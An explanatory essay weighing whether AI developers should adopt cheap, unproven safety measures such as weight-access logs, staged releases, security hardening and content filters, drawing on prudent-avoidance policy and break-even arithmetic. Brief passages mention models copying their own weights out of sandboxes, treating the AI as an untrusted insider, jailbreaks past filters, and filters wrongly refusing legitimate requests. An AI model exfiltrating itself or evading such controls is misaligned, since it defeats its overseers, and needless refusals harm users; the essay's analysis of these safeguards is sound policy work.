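# Low-cost precautions by AI developers when their benefit is uncertain

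## What the measures are, and what "low cost" and "uncertain benefit" mean

Companies that build large AI models can take many safety measures that seem inexpensive but whose value nobody has measured. For example, a developer could log every time a person or program accesses its *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its safeguards, so the developer has reason to want to know who has accessed them. The log would take some engineering time and storage, and the developer has to decide whether to build it without knowing if it will ever help. There may never be a theft, the log may miss one, or nobody may read the entry until it is too late.

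Developers face the same decision with staged releases, tighter security and content filters. Here, a *low-cost measure* is a safety measure whose full cost to the developer and its users is small compared with the harm it might prevent. A measure costing millions can qualify if the possible disaster is large enough, so judging whether a measure is low-cost requires some estimate of how bad the disaster could be. *Uncertain benefit* means doubt about whether the harm would occur, whether the measure would prevent it, or both.

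### The measures

*Access logging* means recording who or what used a model, its weights or its tools, so that somebody can review the record. Logging access to weights is meant to help detect theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explained the incentive to steal them: training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a stolen model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The owner may never notice the theft, as the trade outlet SecurityWeek pointed out, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original untouched. A log may reveal the copying, but it cannot stop it by itself, and it covers only the copies of the weights that the developer knows about. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) therefore includes a registry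 of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. (Developers may follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.) Developers can also log what users type. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a menu of possible practices, includes this because some attacks consist of many repeated queries, which a reviewer can spot only in a record.

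*Staged deployment* means releasing a model to successively larger groups, with a decision before each step. It targets misuse by users and unforeseen failures. The UK government's list of stages starts with further training and use inside the company. Next comes public release through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines, and then extra powers such as internet access. The last steps, such as publishing the weights, are irreversible. A developer that starts with a small group can notice harm and respond while the harm is still small. In the Code's version, vetted users come first and access widens as monitoring results come in. The decisions matter as much as the stages, because a company that widens access on a fixed schedule, whatever happens with the first users, learns nothing from the delay.

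*Security hardening* means reducing the ways people or AI agents can reach systems they should not. (An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as by running code, without a person approving each step.) Hardening is meant to prevent both theft and unauthorised actions by agents. Much of it is ordinary computer security, such as multi-factor login and prompt software updates, but some is specific to AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described more than 100 security controls when it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the secure environment, which makes the weights slow to steal because the files are so large. RAND estimates that frontier models are terabytes in size. If the limit were, say, one megabyte per second, copying out a two-terabyte file would take about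 23 days, during which the security team could detect the theft.

Developers often run agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that limits what a program or agent can reach. The Code lists sandboxes as a protection against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its plans, treats the AI system itself as an untrusted insider, much as a security team would treat an employee who might be working for someone else.

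A *safety filter* is a separate classifier that reads a model's inputs or outputs and blocks certain content to prevent misuse by users. Anthropic deliberately made its filters for Claude Opus 4 narrow. It trained them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the aim of blocking long, step-by-step assistance rather than single facts that anyone can look up. A filter runs on the developer's servers, so it can't stop someone who has stolen the weights and runs the model elsewhere. Its value therefore depends partly on how well the weights are secured.

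### Two uncertainties

A developer may be unsure whether a harm, such as the theft of model weights, would happen without the measure. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. That is too few to estimate how often leaks happen. The damage from the next leak is even harder to estimate because it depends on what the model can do, and developers are sometimes unsure of that too. Anthropic, for example, put stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model's abilities called for them.

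The developer may also doubt that the measure would work. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and found them sharply divided over limits on output from systems with access to weights. Some thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. The experts agreed more readily on which measures belong on a list than on which are most effective. A measure can also work as intended and still prevent nothing. RAND points out that there are many separate routes to the weights, and that strength on one does not make up for weakness on another. For example, a perfect log on the main copy does little to protect the weights if a forgotten second copy sits on a badly protected machine.

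The developer needs both answers because the benefit is the probability of the harm, multiplied by the share of cases in which the measure would prevent it and by the size of the loss. If the developer knows each of the first two numbers only to within a factor of ten, it knows the benefit only to within a factor of a hundred, even if it knows the size of the loss exactly. This uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a measure breaks even, meaning that the expected loss it averts equals its cost.

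Engineers can get such numbers for common accidents by counting, but not for rare and severe harms. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 2% chance per year of losing its weights, and that some measure would halve the chance. The probability of a year with no thefts among ten developers is about 82% without the measure and 90% with it. A year without thefts is likely either way, so it provides almost no evidence of whether the measure works. Observing five thefts among developers without the measure would take about 250 developer-years on average, and by then the models and the thieves would both have changed. Logging further complicates the count because a developer with a log will discover thefts that a developer without one misses, so logging may appear to be associated with more theft.

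Shah and colleagues use the term *evidence dilemma* for the general problem that developers have to research and prepare protections before they have clear evidence of dangerous capabilities. They argue that nobody can wait to observe a severe harm before deciding how to respond.

Tests help somewhat, mostly in judging whether a measure works. A *red team*, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, can try to get past a filter and report how hard it was. Real attackers may put in far more effort, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections. They concede that more research is needed on how the difficulty of an attack relates to overall risk. Even a very good test doesn't measure how many real attackers there are.

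### What counts as a cost

Precautions use developers' money, computing and staff time, and cause delays. Filters use computing in particular. Their *compute overhead* is the extra processing they need, as a share of what the model needs without them. Anthropic described the overhead of its own filters as moderate. Hardening takes staff time and often makes work less convenient. Whether it is "low-cost" depends on how much of it a developer does. RAND sets out five security levels and finds that cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next. Good password policies and multi-factor login belong near the bottom. The top level includes keeping stored weights on a network with no outside connection, and RAND judged that level unattainable in 2024.

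A developer may already have most of the lower-level measures in place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which applies the same approach to technical know-how instead of weights, observes that most leading developers might already follow the basic practices. For those developers, the basic practices would add almost no cost or benefit. Some measures also have benefits unrelated to the original threat. Anthropic found that limiting outbound data forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect other problems.

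The measures can also burden users. A safeguard may block a legitimate request, which is called a *false refusal*. The UK government warns that restrictions can affect safety researchers studying how a model behaves, or people looking for help with self-harm. Users may also wait longer for each answer while a filter checks it, or for the model itself if they are not in the first group to get it. The UK government's examples of trusted users are established enterprises, non-profits and universities, so a private individual or a new firm would probably get access later. Keeping logs can also reduce users' privacy. Investigators of serious misuse may need logs from several months earlier, but the longer a developer keeps them, the more information it holds about people who did nothing wrong.

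These costs to users may hardly appear in the developer's accounts, so a measure can look low-cost to the company that adopts it even when its total cost is high. The costs are still easier to measure than the benefits, because a developer cannot observe catastrophes that did not happen. It can, as the UK government suggests, sample blocked requests and count how many it should have let through.

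Some costs come once, when a measure is set up (*set-up costs*), and others last as long as the measure does (*running costs*). Building the access log is a set-up cost, while storing its entries is a running cost. So is paying someone to read the entries and follow up the odd ones, which a developer can easily forget to budget for. A filter requires training a classifier and then paying for extra processing on every request, so its running cost grows with use. Anthropic also expects to keep improving its filters as people find new jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards). Staged deployment may need little building, but it delays each new model.

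A developer can drop some measures if they turn out to be useless. Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the protections on Claude Opus 4 if it concluded that the model had not reached the relevant level of danger. Switching off a filter ends its processing costs and false refusals, though it does not recover the money already spent. Other measures are much harder to reverse. RAND's upper security levels may require a developer to change how it sets up its data centres. A user who waited three months for a model cannot get that time back, and personal data may leak from a log before the developer deletes it. Leaving a measure out can be just as permanent, since a developer that has published its weights can no longer recall them or release them in stages.

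### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what the developer that hasn't built the log should do. Some think it should adopt low-cost measures now, because proof may come only after a disaster. Others think it should wait for evidence that a measure prevents harm, since small burdens add up and fall partly on users. A third group would tie measures to *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, so that developers take on the burden when their systems become dangerous. Still others think low cost is the wrong test and that a developer should have to show that its measures are enough, for example through a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

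## The case for adopting cheap measures before they are proven

People who favour building the access log now think the developer needs to know only whether the benefit exceeds the cost, not how large the benefit is. A rough guess can settle that when the cost is small and the possible loss is huge. If the developer waits, someone could steal the weights while researchers are still studying whether logs help. Because thefts are so rare, a developer that insists on proof may wait indefinitely, a worry that Casper and colleagues share in their critique of evidence-based AI policy.

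### The Rio Declaration and prudent avoidance

Governments faced the same problem with pollution. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), they agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation. Writers often trace the precautionary principle to this sentence, though it is milder than the principle's reputation suggests. It applies only to grave threats, and the only reason for delay it rules out is scientific uncertainty. A government can still reject a measure because it costs too much or would not work.

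A stronger version of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Declaration of the late 1990s, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. Under it, an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it. The case for cheap measures needs only the milder version, since developers can log access to their models without having to stop building them.

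The Rio wording refers to cost-effective measures, but nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective when its effect is unknown. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University had already suggested a way around this problem in 1989, in a paper with Nair and Florig for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The paper covered the electric and magnetic fields around power lines, household wiring and appliances. Laboratory work had shown that such fields could change living cells, but nobody knew whether they made people ill.

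Regulators usually assume that more of a suspected poison is worse, and set a limit on it. Seven US states had set such limits for the fields around transmission lines. Morgan and his co-authors objected that the science didn't support the assumption, because some experiments had found effects only within certain ranges, so a weaker field was not necessarily safer. They had also tried a full risk analysis, but they could not define a dose because they did not know which property of the field would do the damage, if any did. When they modelled several plausible relationships between exposure and illness, they got so many possible outcomes that the results were useless for policy.

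They then compared five options. A government could do nothing until the science improved, only inform the public, limit the fields from transmission lines, or make those fields similar to the ones people meet in daily life. They developed the fifth option, *prudent avoidance*, furthest. It means looking systematically for ways to keep people out of the fields, whatever the source, and adopting only those with modest costs. They compared it to diet, where someone who reads that fibre might prevent cancer may well eat more of it, but reasonable people don't hire a helicopter to fly high-fibre bread to a ski resort.

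Morgan and his co-authors put a ceiling on spending. They argued that it makes no sense to spend more to spare one person a possible hazard than society spends to prevent one death from a known hazard. They concluded that a utility might be justified in spending up to some thousands of dollars for each person it kept out of the fields around power lines, but not much more. In practice, that meant routing new lines away from houses but leaving old lines in place, and redesigning new appliances if the change added little to the price. They also proposed charging a utility a fixed fee for every person living within a set distance of a new line. The utility would then move the line whenever that cost less than paying the fees.

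An AI developer can likewise add logging fairly cheaply to a storage system that it is still designing, but changing a data centre that is already running would cost it much more.

### What regulators did and what researchers found

The California Public Utilities Commission adopted a policy of this kind in 1993. The electricity company PG&E applied it using two definitions, which the commission later quoted. A no-cost measure is a design choice that weakens a power project's magnetic field at no added cost. A low-cost measure adds about 4% or less to the project's total cost and weakens the field by roughly 15% or more at the edge of the strip of land the line occupies. In one case the commission found that a planned substation complied because its main equipment would stand more than 1,250 feet from the nearest private property.

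The California Public Utilities Commission reviewed the policy thirteen years later in its *Opinion on Commission Policies Addressing Electromagnetic Fields Emanating from Regulated Utility Facilities* (2006). It kept the 4% benchmark while admitting that it could not determine whether the fields harmed anyone. It also replaced the term "prudent avoidance" with "low-cost/no-cost", which it considered clearer.

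Under these rules, the utilities did not have to estimate a health benefit. They only had to meet a budget and a target for reducing the field. But a utility could comply fully and protect nobody, because weakening a field by 15% might not prevent any disease. An AI developer could make the same mistake. If it budgeted 4% of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, it would have about $3 million for security. It could spend that money halving the number of employees with access to the weights and still not know whether theft had become less likely.

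The low cost helped people with opposite views of the danger to agree. The California Public Utilities Commission recorded that PG&E held there was no scientific basis for believing the fields caused harm, yet saw no reason to depart from the 1993 policy. PG&E may have found the policy easier to accept because the commission had declined to set a numerical exposure limit, which could have cost the company much more.

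Meanwhile, researchers kept looking for health effects, especially childhood leukaemia. *A pooled analysis of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia* (Ahlbom et al., 2000) combined individual records from nine studies. It found essentially no added risk for the 99.2% of children whose homes had average fields below 0.4 microtesla (a unit of magnetic field strength). Above that level, the estimated risk doubled, with a confidence interval from 1.27 to 3.13 times the normal risk. But that estimate was based on only 44 children with leukaemia and 62 without it.

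Largely because of such studies, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the fields as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" in 2002, GreenFacts reports. In *Pooled analysis of recent studies on magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia*, Kheifets and colleagues (2010) combined seven later studies and estimated that the odds of leukaemia were 1.44 times the normal level in homes with fields of 0.3 microtesla or more. Their confidence interval ran from 0.88 to 2.36, so the result was also consistent with no effect. They saw no reason to change the "possibly carcinogenic" label.

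After two decades of further research, nobody could tell whether the precautions had prevented any illness. Even if the danger is real and starts at 0.4 microtesla, weakening every field by 15% would bring only the homes between 0.4 and about 0.47 below that level. This history therefore isn't evidence that prudent avoidance works, but it does show how long a provisional policy can last. The Californian regulator had described its 1993 policy as interim. In the summary of its 2006 decision, it promised to reconsider if studies showed that the fields were harmful, but made no such promise if studies kept finding no harm. A developer that adopts a measure provisionally should expect to pay the running costs for a long time, unless it decides at the start what would make it stop.

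### When a measure breaks even

Prudent avoidance limits what a precaution may cost but doesn't specify a minimum chance that it will work. Weather forecasters use the *cost-loss model* to decide when a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose someone organising an outdoor party can pay C for a tent or risk losing a larger amount L if it rains. If the probability of rain is p, the average loss without the tent is p × L, so the tent is worth having when p × L is greater than C.

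The tent is supposed to prevent the whole loss. Safety measures for AI rarely do that, so the model needs one more number, e, for the share of the loss that the measure averts. Let p be the chance of the harm in a given year, L the size of the loss and C the yearly cost of the measure. Without the measure, the developer expects to lose p × L a year. With it, the developer pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L. The measure is worthwhile when the second total is smaller:

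C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both sides gives

p × e × L > C

The left side is the expected loss averted, and the measure breaks even when the two sides are equal.

In an invented example, a log costs $2 million a year, the theft of a model's weights would cause $1 billion of damage, and the chance of a theft is 2% a year. The expected loss is then $20 million a year, so the log pays for itself if it averts more than 10% of that loss. The table shows how this break-even share changes under other assumptions about the theft, with the log's cost fixed at $2 million a year.

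| Yearly chance of theft | Loss of $200 million | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | never pays | 100% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

The argument for adopting now is strongest towards the bottom right. With a 2% chance of theft and a $1 billion loss, a developer should build the log even if its best estimate is that the log would avert between 15% and 90% of the damage, because the benefit exceeds the cost at either end of that range. More research would be useful for other reasons but wouldn't change the decision. In the top left corner, the log isn't worth building even if it works perfectly. A developer that doesn't know which corner it is in therefore can't decide on the basis of the log's low cost alone.

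### Adopting a measure during a trial

A developer may also think that a measure has a good chance of doing nothing. Suppose, keeping the same invented figures, that it gives the measure a 30% chance of averting half the loss and a 70% chance of averting none, and plans a six-month trial to find out whether it works. The developer has to choose whether to run the measure across the whole company during the trial or wait for the result.

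Over half a year the chance of a theft is about 1%, so the expected loss is $10 million. Adopting the measure reduces that loss by an expected 30% × 50% × $10 million, or $1.5 million, and costs $1 million. The developer should therefore adopt it during the trial, even though it believes the measure probably won't work. If the chance of its working were 20%, the expected savings would equal the cost, and below 20% the developer would do better to wait.

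This assumes that the developer can run the trial without adopting the measure everywhere. Sometimes full use is the only way to learn whether a measure works, and then adoption looks better. Suppose the chance of success is 15%. Six months of use would avert $750,000 in harm on average and cost $1 million, a loss of $250,000. But if the measure proved effective, each further year of use would avert $10 million in harm for $2 million, a gain of $8 million. A 15% chance of that gain is worth $1.2 million in the first year, which outweighs the loss. Counting just one year after the trial, adoption pays whenever the chance of success is above about 8%.

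The calculation depends on the developer dropping the measure if it fails. If the developer had to keep it permanently, a 15% chance of success would mean spending $2 million a year to avert an average of $1.5 million. Set-up costs also weaken the case because the developer can't get them back. With a 30% chance of success and a further $3 million to install the measure, the first six months would cost $4 million and avert an average of $1.5 million. The developer would then need a little over a year of further use, on average, to make up the difference.

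This reasoning therefore applies most strongly to measures that a developer can withdraw or that produce evidence. A safety filter is easy to withdraw, and Anthropic kept that option open for its precautionary safeguards of 2025. A staged release produces evidence at every stage. An access log might show, long before any theft, that far more accounts can reach the weights than anyone realised. Rebuilding a data centre to make it more secure is expensive to undo, and the developer learns little from the work until most of the money is spent, so it would need stronger evidence before starting.

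The trial must also be able to show whether the measure works. Real thefts are too rare for that, so the developer would have to rely on a red team. The developer also needs to decide beforehand which result would make it drop the measure, or the trial may become a reason to keep whatever is already running.

### Guesses about the harm

The figures of 2% and $1 billion are invented, and a real developer would have little better to use, given how few past leaks RAND found. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, draws on the economist Frank Knight's idea of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* argues that advanced AI also involves a deeper uncertainty, because nobody can think of all the relevant events. If so, a developer couldn't measure p and L properly even with more time and money.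 Any table of break-even points covers only the disasters that somebody thought to include.

When L is very large, the calculation no longer helps a developer choose between measures. If the theft of a model could cause $1 trillion of damage and has a 2% chance of happening each year, a $2 million measure has to avert only 0.01% of the expected loss to justify its cost. Almost nobody could prove that a measure falls short of that, so the developer would end up approving every proposal. A spending ceiling like the one for power lines helps because it applies however large the guess about L is.

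Measures also overlap. Suppose a developer is considering ten measures that each cost $2 million a year and would each avert 20% of a $20 million expected loss if used alone. Each passes the 10% test when judged separately. But if each averts 20% of whatever loss the others have left, the first averts 20% of the original loss, the second 16%, the third about 13% and the fourth just over 10%. The fifth averts only about 8%, which is worth less than it costs, and the remaining five avert even less. A developer that approves measures separately can therefore buy too many, even if it judges each one correctly in isolation. It should ask what each measure adds to those it already has. Some measures are instead worth more in combination than alone. A log, for example, is worth little unless someone is assigned to read it.

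### Measures that do harm

A precaution can make things worse as well as waste money. According to Ethics Unwrapped, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the precautionary principle incoherent because it directs attention to the harm a technology might do and away from the harm that restricting it might do. Restrictions on AI could, for example, delay medical research. This objection is much weaker against an access log than against a ban, but even low-cost measures can do harm, since logs can leak and filters can block legitimate requests.

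The developer should add such harms to C. Suppose the log in the first example has a 1% chance each year of leaking users' data, and a leak would do $100 million of damage. That adds $1 million to the yearly cost, so the log has to avert 15% of the loss from theft to break even, instead of 10%. Such harms may be about as hard to estimate as the benefits. If the developer counts a speculative theft but leaves out a speculative data leak because it is unproven, it biases the calculation in favour of the log.

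Some harms come from how people react to a precaution. Morgan and his co-authors warned that a limit on field strength could give the public a false sense of protection. Engineers at an AI company might likewise become careless about who gets access to the weights because they assume the log will catch any abuse. If that effect were strong enough, e would be negative and the measure would not be worth adopting even if it were free.

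The Office of Technology Assessment paper also describes how a precaution can hurt the company that takes it. If a manufacturer redesigned its electric blankets to remove the fields, people with leukaemia might sue, arguing that the redesign proved the old blankets dangerous. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to add a safeguard because its lawyers could worry that it would look like an admission that earlier models were unsafe. This legal risk matters to the company but isn't a harm to society as a data leak is. A regulator that wanted companies to act early would have reason to make sure that courts didn't treat precautions as admissions of this kind.

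### Robust decision making

Adding more terms to the calculation does not help if nobody can estimate them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical and highly uncertain settings. They add that it struggles with effects on public goods and with harms that can't be quantified, both of which are central to governing advanced AI. Their criticism applies to the break-even condition, which is a small cost-benefit analysis.

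One alternative they describe is *robust decision making*, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. The analyst tests each option against many plausible futures, rather than a single best estimate, and looks for one that does acceptably well across them on several measures of success. For an access log, the futures might differ in the number and skill of thieves. The measures of success might include the number of thefts, the privacy of users and the staff time lost. If the log did badly on privacy in most futures, the developer could try a version that records which account opened the weights but not what users typed.

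Climate economists have worked with such methods for some time. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, names two rules for choosing when no one can assign probabilities. The *max-min* rule picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The *min-max regret* rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for the same future. The two rules can give opposite answers about the same measure. The table below uses the same invented figures as before to show the total yearly cost, including the expected loss from theft, in three possible futures.

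| Future | With the measure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of theft, measure averts half the loss | $12 million | $20 million |
| 2% chance of theft, measure averts nothing | $22 million | $20 million |
| No chance of theft | $2 million | $0 |

Under the max-min rule, the developer should not adopt the measure, because the worst outcome would cost $22 million with it and $20 million without it. This seems odd for a cautious rule. But following the rule means assuming the worst about the measure as well as the thieves, so a developer would reject any precaution that might fail, however little it cost. The review notes that max-min decisions are often too conservative. Under the regret rule, the developer should adopt the measure, because the most it could regret is the $2 million spent for nothing, compared with $8 million if it doesn't adopt it.

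The regret rule captures the intuition behind low-cost precautions well, since the most a developer can waste is what it spends on the measure, plus any harm the measure does. The rule doesn't require probabilities for the three futures, but someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. Without the first row, doing nothing would be the best choice under the rule, so a sceptic who thinks the measure can't work will not accept the result. Ziosi and colleagues caution that the suitability of these techniques for advanced AI is largely untested. A developer can also test its options only against futures it has imagined. If it lists only thefts by outsiders, it won't find out whether the log would still be reliable against an employee who can edit the entries.

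## The case for waiting for evidence

Most people who want evidence before precautions are writing about laws. A government requiring every developer to keep an access log is quite different from a company choosing to keep one, so an argument against the requirement may give the company little reason not to keep a log.

### Objections to laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to this emphasis on hypothetical risks in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and that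 the bill could hurt American competitiveness. Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that any approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both the letter and the veto to argue against them.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of human extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. The second is to reason from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody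 has a comparable model of technological progress and politics. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork in this case.

Guesses about the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and practised forecasters tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures very close to zero.

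Track records don't help much in deciding whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster overstates any smaller risk, sometimes by a factor of thousands. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead.

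These errors matter because a policymaker who multiplies a 1% chance by billions of lives could conclude that governments should stop AI development altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to do that on so little evidence. They also argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A reader commented under the essay that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

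Other writers worry more about getting stuck with a bad law. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin that "we just don't know enough yet" about the technology to govern it, and that early rules could lock society into a worse path. Dickinson and Frazier, writing in Lawfare in 2025, describe a cycle of marvel, anxiety and legislation that goes back to the first lifts, and argue that premature regulation does more damage than further study. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends relying on the general principles of the common law, which long predate the technologies they now govern. According to chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law*, the economist John Cochrane would also wait to regulate AI until people have experience of its effects and drawbacks.

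Another Lawfare article responds that governments have often acted on risks they could only estimate, such as those from climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. Druzin and colleagues go further, arguing that international law already obliges states to act against the threat of extinction from AI, even without scientific certainty.

### What carries over to a company's own decision

Much of this doesn't apply to a company that wants to build an access log for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts may be useful to companies, and they object only to using them in public policy. A company spending its own money doesn't have to justify the decision to everyone who disagrees. It can also drop the log next year if the log proves useless, whereas a legislature may take much longer to repeal a law.

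A voluntary precaution differs less from a legal requirement when the burden falls on users. If every leading developer adopted the same overcautious filter, someone with a legitimate question about toxicology would have nowhere else to ask it, much as if a law had required the filter. Voluntary measures can also become the standard that regulators later expect.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk of catastrophe is negligible, and a company could apply the same test to its own precautions. An access log might pass, because theft would harm the company even if the stolen model never hurt anyone. Suppose a theft would cost the company the whole $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly took to train, the chance of a theft is 2% a year, and the log would prevent half of the loss. The company could justify spending up to $780,000 a year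 on the log. A $2 million log would fail the test. To justify it, the company would have to count wider damage from the theft, which is much harder to estimate.

Cass Sunstein's objection that precautions have risks of their own carries over more fully to AI developers. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes his description of the idea behind the precautionary principle, that regulators should guard against potential harms "even if causal chains are unclear". A regulator or company that took this literally would also have to guard against the harm its own precaution might do, so the principle would forbid both acting and doing nothing.

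But waiting is risky too, so this is an argument for counting the harms on both sides, which the break-even condition already allows. People who favor waiting need a further reason to require evidence before adopting even a low-cost precaution.

### Small costs compound

One reason to wait is that a developer has many cheap measures to consider, and their costs add up. Suppose ten measures each add 2% to the cost of running a model for users. Together they add 20% if each adds 2% of the original cost, or about 22% if each adds 2% to a cost that already includes the earlier measures (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22).

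Suppose that serving the model costs $100 million a year and that misuse would otherwise cause an expected $20 million of damage a year. The first measure costs $2 million, so it looks worthwhile if it averts more than a tenth of the damage. All ten together cost about $22 million, which is more than they could save even if they prevented all misuse.

The burden on users also adds up. If ten filters each wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block about 9.6%. Real filters would probably often block the same odd-looking requests, so the total would be lower, but a developer that tested each filter separately wouldn't know how much lower.

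Opponents of regulation make a similar complaint about laws. *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from a think tank called the International Center for Law & Economics, counts more than 1,000 AI-related bills introduced by US state lawmakers in recent years and predicts massive compliance costs from inconsistent rules. The number overstates the burden because bills aren't yet laws, but a company operating in many states does have to comply with whatever passes in each of them.

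Compounding is a good reason to limit the total cost of precautions, but a weaker reason to demand proof that each one works. A developer could cap spending on unproven measures at 5% of its serving costs and fund the most promising ones. Choosing among them would still take some evidence, but much less than proving that any of them worked.

### Set-up costs cannot be recovered

Waiting has value because a developer can't recover its set-up costs. The Dispatch makes this argument about regulators, comparing them to businesses that hold *real options*, which are opportunities to invest now or later. The benefit of acting now has to outweigh the loss of the chance to decide later with better information.

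The earlier example involved a six-month trial of a measure with a 30% chance of averting half the loss from theft. Adopting the measure immediately cost $1 million and averted an average of $1.5 million in losses. A variant of this example adds a set-up cost of $2 million.

Adopting now costs the developer $3 million over the six months. Waiting has an expected set-up cost of $600,000, because the developer pays the $2 million only if the trial succeeds, which has a 30% chance. Adopting now therefore costs $2.4 million more than waiting but averts only $1.5 million in losses, so the developer should wait.

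A more general version shows how much difference the set-up cost makes. If q is the chance that the measure works, adopting now averts an expected $5 million × q over the six months. The extra cost is $1 million for running the measure, plus $2 million × (1 − q), the expected waste on installing something that fails. Adopting now is better when

5q > 1 + 2(1 − q)

which means that q must be above 3/7, or about 43%. Without the set-up cost, 20% was enough. At the original 30%, the developer should adopt immediately only if the set-up cost is below about $700,000.

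The argument for waiting is strong when the precaution is rebuilding a data centre, but weak when it is a log that an engineer can switch on in an afternoon. It also assumes that installation will cost the same later. In the example, the developer should adopt the measure now if waiting until after the trial would raise the installation cost from $2 million to more than $5 million.

Waiting can also leave too little time to prepare. LawAI, a research organisation that works on law and AI, argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI, so they can't wait until the technology exists. Similarly, if a security measure takes a long time to install, a developer that waits for evidence of a planned theft may not finish installing it before the theft happens.

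### False confidence and better uses of the same effort

Even a low-cost precaution may do harm if it doesn't work and people rely on it. Several experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) raised this worry. One commented that staged deployment could create false assurance if the early stages missed major risks. Some feared that risk assessments before training could become "security theatre", and several feared that companies might use them to justify training dangerous models. Others thought that risk committees and similar bodies could give a false sense of security, and one pointed to finance, where such arrangements were often ineffective or open to gaming.

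These opinions about what might happen don't show how often safety measures make developers careless. A developer that knows a measure is unproven may be less likely to trust it too much. The danger seems greatest when the people who make release decisions hear that a safeguard is in place but not how little anyone knows about it.

A weak measure can also displace a better one. Suppose a security team has time for only one project this year, and each option costs $1 million. An access log would avert 10% of a $20 million expected loss, or $2 million. Requiring two people to approve each use of the model's weights would avert 30%, or $6 million. Both save more than they cost, but choosing the log gives up $4 million of further protection. A developer would miss this difference if it checked only whether the log was worth more than its price.

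Even a rich company could have this problem, because experienced security engineers are harder to find than money. The solution is to compare measures, which again requires some evidence of how well they work.

### What the experts in the 2024 survey thought

Uuk and colleagues tried to supply evidence of this kind. They drew up a list of 27 safety measures from the literature and refined it through a workshop. They contacted 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Of these, 76 (25%) completed the survey.

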